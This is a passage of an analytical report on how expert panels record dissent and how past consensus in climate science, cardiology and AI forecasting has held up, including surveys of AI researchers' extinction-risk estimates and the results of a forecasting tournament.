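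In 2025, Bengio described three groups of experts. Some considered loss of control implausible in the "next several years", some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. All agreed that the AI systems of the time couldn't cause it.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described only two groups. One considers loss-of-control scenarios implausible, and the other considers them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because of their severity. The people who thought loss of control likely no longer have their own category. They may have changed their minds, but more probably someone merged two groups to shorten a sentence. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent is now in the same group as someone who puts it at 70 per cent, and a minister who reads only the latest edition wouldn't know that anyone holds the higher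 estimate.

The 2026 edition explains the dispute better than the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues divide it into disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. Sceptics argue either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This breakdown is much more useful than the statement that opinion "varies greatly", because a reader can look for evidence on each point.

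None of these passages gives the number of experts in each group. The 2025 sentence would be accurate if 90 per cent of specialists found loss of control implausible and 5 per cent found it likely, or if the percentages were reversed. Reporting the range keeps minorities at both ends from being left out, but it also gives a handful of people the same space as a large majority.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus (Tegmark and colleagues) also states that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control, but it supports this by quoting the safety report's description of the three groups, so it isn't a second, independent finding.

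### The missing ice in the 2007 sea-level range

Leaving a dispute out of a number can be even worse than leaving it out of the text, because readers rarely ask what a number excludes. The IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise left out a dispute in this way.

Seas rise when water warms and expands, when ice on land melts, and when ice sheets slide into the ocean faster. By 2007, satellites had shown that some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica were speeding up. The computer models of the time couldn't reproduce the speedup, so nobody knew whether it would stop, continue or get much worse.

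In the IPCC's 2001 report, experts widely agreed that the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to raise sea levels substantially this century. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer (2012) used interviews and IPCC documents to trace how that agreement broke down. New observations contributed, and so did the way the IPCC chose authors for its next report and divided them into writing groups, which made it harder for them to agree on a range of possible futures. They ended up making no projection for West Antarctica.

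The headline range for the 2090s was a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres, which excluded any future acceleration in ice flow. The authors said so beside the figures. They also wrote that the acceleration already observed might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range if it grew in step with warming, and that they couldn't rule out more. All of this was within a page or so of the headline figures.

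Many readers misread the new range. The IPCC's best estimates had hardly changed since its 2001 report, which gave a range of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, but some press reports treated the new top figure of 59 as good news. The range was narrower mainly because the IPCC had calculated the other uncertainties differently, and it still left out the uncertainty that worried ice specialists most.

According to De Pryck and Hulme, the climate scientist James Hansen saw the same range as a case of "scientific reticence", in which the need for consensus had led authors to discount new and uncertain work. Oppenheimer and three colleagues (2007) concluded more generally that once governments accepted that the planet was warming, consensus was "no longer as critical to governments as a full exploration of uncertainty". An engineer designing a flood barrier needs to know how high the water could plausibly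 go, and experts who can agree on a middle estimate may not agree on that.

The authors weren't hiding anything, and a made-up number for the ice could have misled people too. But they could have asked each specialist for a separate estimate and printed the results, an approach called expert elicitation, which De Pryck and Hulme suggest for this case. If the estimates had run from almost nothing to more than a metre, planners would at least have known that the experts disagreed about the top of the range, and would have had less reason to read 59 centimetres as a ceiling.

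### What dissent does to a group

Readers lose something when a group hides its disagreements. Psychologists have also studied whether groups with dissenters reach better conclusions.

Suppose three experts are deciding whether an AI agent is safe to release. Six test results suggest it isn't, and three equally strong results suggest it is. All three experts know the reassuring results, but the six worrying ones are split among them, two each. Each expert therefore sees three reasons to release the agent and two reasons not to. If they pool what they know, they will count six reasons against release and three in favour. If they compare opinions first, they will find that they all favour release and may stop before sharing their evidence.

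In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full information. When every student had all the information, about 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that most students started out preferring someone else, which psychologists call a hidden profile, only about a quarter did. Between them, the students in each group had every fact they needed, but they spent the discussion on facts that everyone already knew and that supported their initial views.

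A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod, covering 65 studies and 3,189 groups, supports this. It found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, with the decisive information divided among the members. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups whose members began with different favourites did significantly better, even when all of those favourites were wrong, and better still if one member already preferred the right candidate. Disagreement seems to have helped mostly by making the groups discuss the case more intensively.

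These experiments used small groups and problems with a known answer, and the participants didn't have to consider their careers or governments. But members of an AI panel, like the members of those groups, may each know something the others don't. A company employee may know about an unpublished test, a security analyst may know about an attack that its victim never reported, and a biologist may know which step of an experiment usually fails. The chair of such a panel should therefore be suspicious if its members agree quickly.

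The experiments support including dissenters in the discussion, which is different from listing them in an appendix. The AI Safety Report's footnote option comes when the text is nearly final, too late to change how the group discussed the evidence. The option may still help indirectly, because writers who know a panel member can publish an objection have a reason to listen to it earlier.

### Whether readers should see the disagreement

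Competent experts can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, which counts against the view that science done properly normally produces unanimity. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked whether football referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds, yet a report based on any one team's analysis would have looked sound.

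John Beatty's history of the 1950s radiation panel showed that eminent geneticists hid a thousandfold disagreement. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), which he wrote with the political theorist Alfred Moore, goes further and argues that demanding unanimity harms both the discussion and the honesty of the resulting report. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation, which improves when there is a minority that the others can't simply dismiss.

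Under one proposal, called deliberative acceptance, members agree to let a position stand as the group's, even if some of them don't believe it, because they accept that the group heard them properly. The group then reports who still disagrees and about what. If even the people who lost the argument vouch for how the group conducted it, outsiders have a reason for trust that unanimity couldn't provide.

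Agreement is stronger evidence when dissenters can publish their objections, as two courts illustrate. Judges on the US Supreme Court publish their dissents, so a unanimous ruling there shows that no judge disagreed strongly enough to write one. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its votes secret, so readers can't tell whether its judges agreed.

The UN panel's members let the report stand without endorsing all of it, as its disclaimer says, which resembles half of what Beatty and Moore propose. But the panel doesn't report where its members disagree, so readers can't use the disagreement to judge the agreement.

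The main objection is that people who want to delay action will exploit any dissent they can find. Tobacco companies did this for decades, and one executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." De Pryck and Hulme note that critics of the IPCC have treated the existence of a dissenting minority as enough to discredit a finding. The public may react similarly. In a survey experiment with Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. Journalists are also drawn to disagreement. Computer Weekly headlined its story on the 2024 report *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

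Selective quotation of published dissent is a serious problem, and it would be worse for AI than for most subjects, because companies that stand to lose billions from a regulation could quote a single sceptical footnote for years, and campaigners could do the same with an alarmed one. But hiding dissent makes it more valuable to anyone who discovers it. If an organisation's authority rests on unanimity, one disaffected member can destroy that authority with an article, whereas a panel that has already published a vote of 36 to 4 is much less vulnerable to its four dissenters. So many AI experts already argue in public that a panel could not credibly present them as united.

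A footnote stating that "some members disagree" is the easiest record of dissent to exploit, because a lobbyist can present one person as a faction and nobody can check the reasons. A count of the members who disagree is harder to misuse. De Pryck and Hulme mention a proposal by David Guston, who studies science policy, that experts conducting scientific assessments should vote openly, as courts and parliaments do.

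Most members of an AI panel would have to rely on others' judgment for part of any question, so they should be able to abstain from votes, and the panel should publish the abstentions. It could also ask dissenters to explain their reasons and to name the evidence that would change their minds. The second request is awkward for someone who only wants to delay a decision, but a sincere dissenter can usually meet it, and other researchers can then look for that evidence.

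## How medical and climate consensus has held up

A panel can record every dissent, follow good procedures and still be wrong. It is too early to check most claims about AI, but medical and climate panels have issued consensus statements for long enough that researchers have checked some of them.

### How to score an old consensus

A scorer should start with the sentence the panel published, including its date, scope and any stated confidence, because later summaries are often bolder. If the panel wrote only that a drug "may reduce" the risk of a stroke, the scorer should mark the sentence as unscorable, since counting it as correct would reward vagueness.

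The scorer should also decide in advance which measurement to use, over which years, and how close counts as right. Someone who chooses these after looking at the data can often find a period that makes the panel look right or wrong. A panel that expects the sea to rise by between zero and three metres this century will almost certainly be right, but the range is too wide to be of much use. Many forecasts are also conditional. Climate panels project warming for a given path of emissions, so if countries emit less than that path assumes, a cooler outcome doesn't count against the climate science.

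Medical panels may change their advice because it was wrong or because a better treatment has appeared. Suppose a panel recommends inhaler A for asthma in 2005 and switches to inhaler B in 2015. If a new trial showed that B works better, the old advice was sound for its time. If the trial showed that A was never better than a placebo, the old advice was an error, though perhaps one that anybody would have made in 2005. If trials had already shown by 2005 that A was useless, the panel was at fault. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* captures part of this distinction by counting a reversal only if a medical society's newest guideline contradicted its own earlier advice on a practice and did not put a new test or treatment in its place.

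The easiest mistake in measuring how often expert consensus fails is choosing a biased sample. Doctors' long insistence that acid caused ulcers is a famous error, while advice that held up gets less attention. A list of notorious errors therefore shows that experts can be wrong together, but not how often they are. Finding the rate requires checking every statement of one kind from one source and period, including the unremarkable ones.

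### Experts who lagged behind the trials

In 1992 Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues compared three decades of advice on treating heart attacks with what trials had already shown. They gathered the randomised trials of each treatment, along with the review articles and textbook chapters in which experts advised doctors. They then added the trials one at a time in chronological order and recalculated the combined result at each step, a technique called cumulative meta-analysis. This let them compare the date when the evidence for a treatment became convincing with the date when experts began to recommend it.

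According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, most experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for limited uses, until 13 years after trials could have shown that they worked. For antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots forming, the delay was 10 years. Seven years after the trials had shown that the treatment cut deaths by about 20 per cent, 14 reviews still omitted it or described it as experimental. Meanwhile, several experts kept recommending treatments that did not improve survival or may have harmed patients.

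The phrase "could have shown" needs qualifying, because cumulative meta-analysis wasn't a routine tool when most of these experts were writing, and repeating a test after every trial makes an impressive result more likely to arise by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 20 per cent fall in deaths, though, which was significant at the 0.001 level. The study also covered only one disease, and the advice came from articles and textbooks rather than consensus panels. But it found that competent people summarising a field got important answers wrong, even with good evidence already in print, because they had no systematic way of combining it.

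### How long cardiology recommendations last

To avoid relying on famous failures, Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took every top-grade recommendation from 11 American heart guidelines published between 1998 and 2007. A top-grade recommendation means that doctors should use a treatment or procedure. Four reviewers then looked for each recommendation in that guideline's next edition, published between 2006 and 2013.

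Of 619 recommendations, the next edition kept 495 (80 per cent), downgraded or reversed 57 (9 per cent) and left out 67 (11 per cent). The share kept depended on the evidence behind the recommendations.

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept in the next edition |
|---|---|
| More than one randomised trial | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

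The middle row makes recommendations based on one trial or on observational studies look more durable than they were. After Neuman and colleagues accounted for differences between the guidelines, these recommendations had about 3.5 times the odds of being dropped, downgraded or reversed as those based on several trials. For recommendations based on opinion, the odds were about 3.1 times as high. Both estimates are uncertain and their ranges overlap a great deal, so the only clear difference is between recommendations based on several trials and all the others. According to NEJM Journal Watch, later editions downgraded or reversed only 3.8 per cent of the recommendations based on several trials.

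A recommendation that stayed in the later edition of a guideline may still be wrong. The same societies wrote both editions, and they may have kept some bad advice out of habit or because nobody had tested it. Omissions are also hard to interpret, since a panel might drop a recommendation because it was wrong or because every doctor already followed it.

New studies seldom seemed to be the cause of the downgrades, according to Penn Today, the news service of the team's university. More often, the experts appear to have reinterpreted existing research. This is only suggestive, because the study wasn't designed to find reasons. But if this is right, many of the changes resemble a second panel reaching a different conclusion from the same evidence, which would mean that some of the original recommendations were not very reproducible.

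### Established practices that failed a trial

Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established medical practice. In 146 (40 per cent), the practice was no better than an older or lesser alternative. Another 138 (38 per cent) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

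This doesn't mean that 40 per cent of all medicine is useless, because researchers tend to run trials of practices that somebody doubts. They don't run them on practices such as setting broken legs. Editors may also prefer trials that overturn a practice to trials that confirm one.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, a follow-up by the same group, shows how much the figure depends on the sample and the standard of proof. The group examined 3,017 randomised trials, nearly all published between 2003 and 2017, and found 396 reversals. They report this as 13 per cent of all the trials, but more than a thousand of those tested new treatments. Reversals made up 24 per cent of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, which is the fair comparison with the earlier 40 per cent.

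The team also checked each apparent reversal against a systematic review of other trials, where one existed, and excluded 19 that the reviews contradicted. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and 78 had no review. If only the confirmed cases count, the rate drops to about 13 per cent. The team counted a practice as established if a guideline endorsed it or doctors used it outside trials, so some of these reversals involved common practices that no panel had approved.

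### Evidence or procedure

Neuman's study suggests that a recommendation lasts if the evidence behind it is good. Recommendations based on trials lasted much better than those based on opinion, even though the same societies issued both and presumably followed much the same procedure. Procedure could still explain some of the wide variation between guidelines. One kept 94 per cent of its recommendations and another kept only 15 per cent, but the second probably had only about 13 recommendations to begin with.

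Antman's study is the better evidence that procedure matters, because it compared two ways of summarising the same trials. Experts who relied on reading and judgement took a decade longer to reach the answer than a systematic method would have. The two findings are consistent, since a good procedure helps experts use the available evidence but can't make up for missing evidence.

More recent guidelines are not much better supported by evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with nearly 11,000 recommendations. Only 14 per cent of the recommendations had the highest level of evidence, a share that did not improve over the 12 years, and 46 per cent rested on expert opinion. The societies gave 49 per cent of the recommendations their strongest grade, so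 at least 71 per cent of those must have lacked the highest level of evidence.

The guidelines also averaged only 29 out of 56 points for rigour of development. They scored lowest on items such as searching systematically for studies, setting criteria for which studies to include, and documenting outside review. These studies do not show that guidelines with higher scores last longer. A direct test would compare recommendations from well-run and badly run panels that had similar evidence.

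### Temperature and sea level

The IPCC issued its first report in 1990, so scientists can now compare several of its projections with what happened.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) collects several earlier comparisons of projected and observed temperatures. Roger Pielke Jr. found in 2008 that the 1990 report had projected more warming than occurred, but that the next three reports, taken together, were in line with observations. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported 0.33°C of warming over the 16 years from 1990, in the upper part of the range projected in the 2001 report. That is a respectable record, but 16 years is a short time to separate a trend from natural variation.

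Sea level has a longer record, with satellite measurements since the early 1990s. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes how Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared the 1996 report's projections with the observed rise. The report's most likely figure for the next 30 years was almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) tested the 2013 report's projections region by region in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* and found good agreement across most of the ocean. Slangen and colleagues (2022) had already called the 2013 projections "highly consistent" with the global figures for 2007 to 2018. The table gives three comparisons in the same units.

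| IPCC report | Period compared | Projected rise per year | Observed rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | About 30 years | 2.6 mm | 3.0 mm |
| 2001 | 1993–2006 | Under 2 mm | 3.3 mm |
| 2013 | 2007–2022 | 4.0 mm | 3.7 mm |

Someone could cite the IPCC's 2001 report to show that it plays down danger, or its 2013 report to show that it exaggerates. The scorer therefore needs to choose the report and the period before looking at the results.

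The 1996 projection was also right partly by luck. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so the contributions from other sources must have been about 1 centimetre too high. Checking only the total would hide how poorly ice sheets were understood, and errors that partly offset each other over 30 years may not do so over 100.

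Camargo and colleagues found that the 2013 report's projection for melting ice and other water moving from land to sea was too high, at 2.3 millimetres a year compared with 1.8 observed. This breakdown is less certain than the total, because the two observed components in their analysis add up to only about 2.5 millimetres of the 3.7-millimetre total.

### The glaciers that were supposed to vanish by 2035

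The best-known mistake in an IPCC report is a 2007 claim, by the working group on the impacts of climate change, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Glaciers that size could hardly melt so fast even if they thinned far more quickly than before. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu, Gusheva and colleagues, 2024) explains that the date came from a 1999 report by a group of glacier specialists, one of many sources in the field that had not necessarily gone through normal peer review. The mistake therefore had little to do with forecasting. Journalists took up the story in early 2010.

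The IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 was wrong on the evidence available when it was printed, and any glaciologist who checked the date could have said so. This was a failure of review rather than of consensus, because the experts had not agreed on the claim, but it still appeared in a report that carried their authority.

Târziu and colleagues doubt that the IPCC has the resources to catch every hidden error in the research it reviews. They add that when one body speaks for a whole science, a single mistake can damage trust in everyone in the field. They quote a paper suggesting that this might prove "one of the more consequential scientific missteps in human history", which they reasonably call an exaggeration. The episode is a good reason to check sources, but it is weak evidence of how often the IPCC is wrong, because people remember it for being unusual.

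### Do climate panels err on the side of least drama?

Brysse and colleagues think that climate assessments tend to understate dangers, not exaggerate them as critics claim, because scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama".

Their main examples include sea level in the 2001 report and Arctic summer sea ice, which by 2007 had shrunk faster than any model in that year's IPCC report had simulated. A third is frozen ground, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere and could release some of it as it thaws. None of the IPCC's projections at the time included that release.

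They also explain why scientists might learn to be cautious. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being insufficiently dramatic. (A hole did open over the Arctic in 2011.)

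Their most direct evidence comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones they published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. If they are right, the reports fail on fidelity as well as accuracy. But two people's impressions can't establish what hundreds of authors privately believed.

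Some of the other evidence is weaker than it first appears. Several of the comparisons that Brysse and colleagues cite use largely the same sea-level measurements, so they aren't separate tests. Brysse and colleagues also count high carbon dioxide emissions as an underestimate, although the IPCC's emissions scenarios describe possible futures and don't predict one. They acknowledge some overestimates, such as the 1990 report's projections of warming and sea-level rise. They found that the IPCC's position on hurricanes was close to that of an independent group of experts, but slightly more forceful. They wrote too early to assess the 2013 sea-level projections, which turned out a little high, or to see whether the pattern of underestimates would last.

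*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) tested part of the idea on a much larger sample of 74 studies published since 1983. The highest figures in individual studies were generally above the highest figures in IPCC reports. Individual studies since 2013 have projected as much as 2.5 metres of rise by 2100, while the top of the 2013 report's range was 82 centimetres. The paper gives caution as one possible explanation and a difference in how the ranges were defined as another. Many studies give a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, whereas the 2013 range had to have only a 66 per cent chance, so its top would be lower even if the people behind both ranges believed the same thing. The highest of several dozen studies will also nearly always exceed a figure that summarises all of them.

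Experts can also underestimate a risk because they don't know about a process that contributes to it, rather than because they are cautious. In 1996, scientists knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise Antarctic ice from below. The errors from such gaps don't necessarily cancel out over time. An ice sheet can lose ice much faster than snowfall can rebuild it, so a model that lacks the fast processes will tend to underestimate ice loss, even if the scientists who built it weren't cautious.

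If caution explains the low published estimates, experts' private estimates should be higher, whereas if ignorance explains them, the private estimates should be too low as well. Ignorance seems to explain the 2001 report, because most experts at the time were also confident that West Antarctica would add little to sea level this century. The 2007 report is harder to classify, because its authors knowingly left any further acceleration of the ice out of the headline range. Brysse and colleagues count this as a case of least drama. Three of the four researchers, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, also wrote the main study of how the report's authors made that decision, so the two papers are not independent support for that reading.

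The evidence that climate assessments understate change is fairly good for ice and poor for temperature. The claim may apply more to how assessments treat processes that nobody can yet model than to climate assessments in general.

### What carries over to AI

Cardiologists could grade the evidence behind each recommendation, and those grades were a good guide to which recommendations would last. AI panels could grade their claims the same way, though most claims about future systems would get a low grade. The survival rates of cardiology recommendations can't be applied to AI claims, because the most severe AI risks have no equivalent of a clinical trial. For the same reason, a warning about the distant future gains little credibility from reappearing in every edition of an AI report. A cardiology recommendation that survives has at least been exposed to new trials that could have overturned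 it.

Climate scientists did best where they had well-understood physics, such as the expansion of water as it warms, and worst where they were missing a process, as with ice sheets in sea-level projections. For now, most AI forecasts are closer to the ice-sheet case because they have little well-understood theory behind them. Engineers in other dangerous industries can estimate risk without a long record of disasters by breaking an accident into smaller failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes how a 1975 study of nuclear reactors did this for a meltdown, estimating the probability of each failure and combining the results. This works only if the engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose AI system that people use in open-ended settings.

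Splitting up a claim is still worthwhile because it makes the claim easier to score. A panel that expects AI agents to cause serious harm to hospitals by 2030 could separately forecast how capable the agents will be, how many criminals will use them and how well hospitals will defend themselves. If the agents prove weaker than expected and the defences much worse, the overall forecast might come true, but the separate forecasts would show that the panel misunderstood the problem, as the 1996 authors misunderstood ice.

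AI panels can also copy how the IPCC now presents what it can't calculate. A chart in its latest set of reports gives likely ranges for sea level and adds a separate dashed curve for unlikely ice-sheet processes that nobody can rule out. This lets planners see the extreme case without mistaking it for the expected one.

The supposed bias towards caution is much less likely to carry over to AI. Brysse and colleagues trace it partly to earth scientists' long suspicion of sudden catastrophes, and partly to critics who punished scientists only for exaggerating. AI researchers don't share that history, they hear complaints from both sides, and some of their employers gain from dramatic forecasts. The fact that climate panels sometimes understated the danger therefore doesn't show that the danger from AI must be greater than an AI panel reports.

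AI assessments could repeat the glacier error in almost the same way. They rely heavily on research that has not been peer-reviewed, and a striking date or percentage can pass from a blog post to a company paper to an official report without anyone checking where it came from. Before a panel publishes such a figure, one member should trace it to its original source, and someone who works on that exact question should read the sentence.

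## How expert claims about AI have turned out

Most of the AI forecasts that can be checked were made in the past ten years, and many came due only in 2025 or 2026. They cover a narrow range of subjects because some claims about AI are much easier to check than others.

| Can anyone check it? | Typical subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Capabilities, dates, harms that have already happened | "AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025" |
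| Partly | Dangers that researchers can imitate safely | "AI helps novices make biological weapons" |
| Not yet | Unprecedented catastrophes | "AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction" |

Waiting does little to settle claims about extinction. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, and both spread the risk evenly over 75 years. The first expert's estimate implies a 97.3 per cent chance of getting through the first ten years safely, and the second's implies 99.9 per cent. If those ten years do pass safely, a reader who began by trusting the experts equally should favour the second by only 50.6 to 49.4. If the danger comes only with much more capable systems, the reader learns even less from those years.

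### What AI researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 about human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones, and repeated most of the questions in 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results of the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered them $50, and described the survey vaguely so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views on AI risk. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied, compared with 21 per cent in 2016 and 17 per cent in 2022. They looked for signs that the people who replied were unusual and found none that would change the results much, but they couldn't rule it out.

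The survey asked when AI would be able to do everything that people do, and it asked in two ways.

| Machines can do this better and more cheaply than people | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (year with a 50% chance) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (year with a 50% chance) | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be close, yet in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

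A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For the tasks question, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two because nobody knows which wording produces better answers.

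The same people can also come to expect some AI milestones later and others sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, while their date for an AI-written bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034.

#### The numbers on extinction

In 2023, each respondent who was asked directly about extinction saw one of three questions, all of which also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

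| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question asked about losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so its answer should be no higher than the first's. Its median was twice as high, as it was in 2022. Each respondent saw only one question, so the inconsistency was between groups of respondents and not within any one person's answers. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

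Grace and colleagues cite a related study that found a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway.

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points. The median was 9 per cent among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 per cent among those who had thought about it little. The first group may know more, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

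Across the three questions, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. A broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes gave the 38 per cent that advocates of a superintelligence treaty cite. These results show that a large minority of the AI researchers who replied, perhaps half, take the possibility seriously. But changing a few words in the question can double the estimated risk, so it isn't safe to conclude that the field puts it at 5 per cent.

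### The open mathematical problem

One of the survey's milestones was for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem without further human input. Examples included the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2023, the combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2050.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date was about 2054, slightly later than the year before (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how likely AI was to solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median answer was 60 per cent (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A quarter of the experts said 81 per cent or more, and another quarter said 30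 per cent or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

The 2023 respondents also expected that AI would take 22 years to routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Todd reports that in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

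A single early solution wouldn't refute the forecast, because someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of a solution by 2050 also sees some chance of one by 2026. But the forecasters also underestimated AI on other mathematical tests. Todd, who argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. His prediction was higher than most of the panel's, but AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had also put the chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

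### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagree about catastrophe can reach agreement through debate. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants forecast alone and in teams, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others.

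The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group substantially changed the other's views.

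In RAND's Delphi experiments, students who knew little about the questions moved their answers towards the middle after a single round, whereas the people here had settled opinions and kept them through months of argument. Whether people converge seems to depend at least as much on how firmly they hold their views as on how good the arguments are.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they didn't risk embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. People who were very worried about AI gave extreme answers on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

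Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another thought that written comment threads couldn't replace a conversation. One reader pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were already an unusual group, since about 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many members of that movement worry about AI. Although the tournament is good evidence of how persistent this disagreement is, it is therefore poor evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

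#### How the short-range forecasts scored

By late 2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

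| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their view of any long-range risk. The scores therefore don't show that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk are more accurate.

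The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

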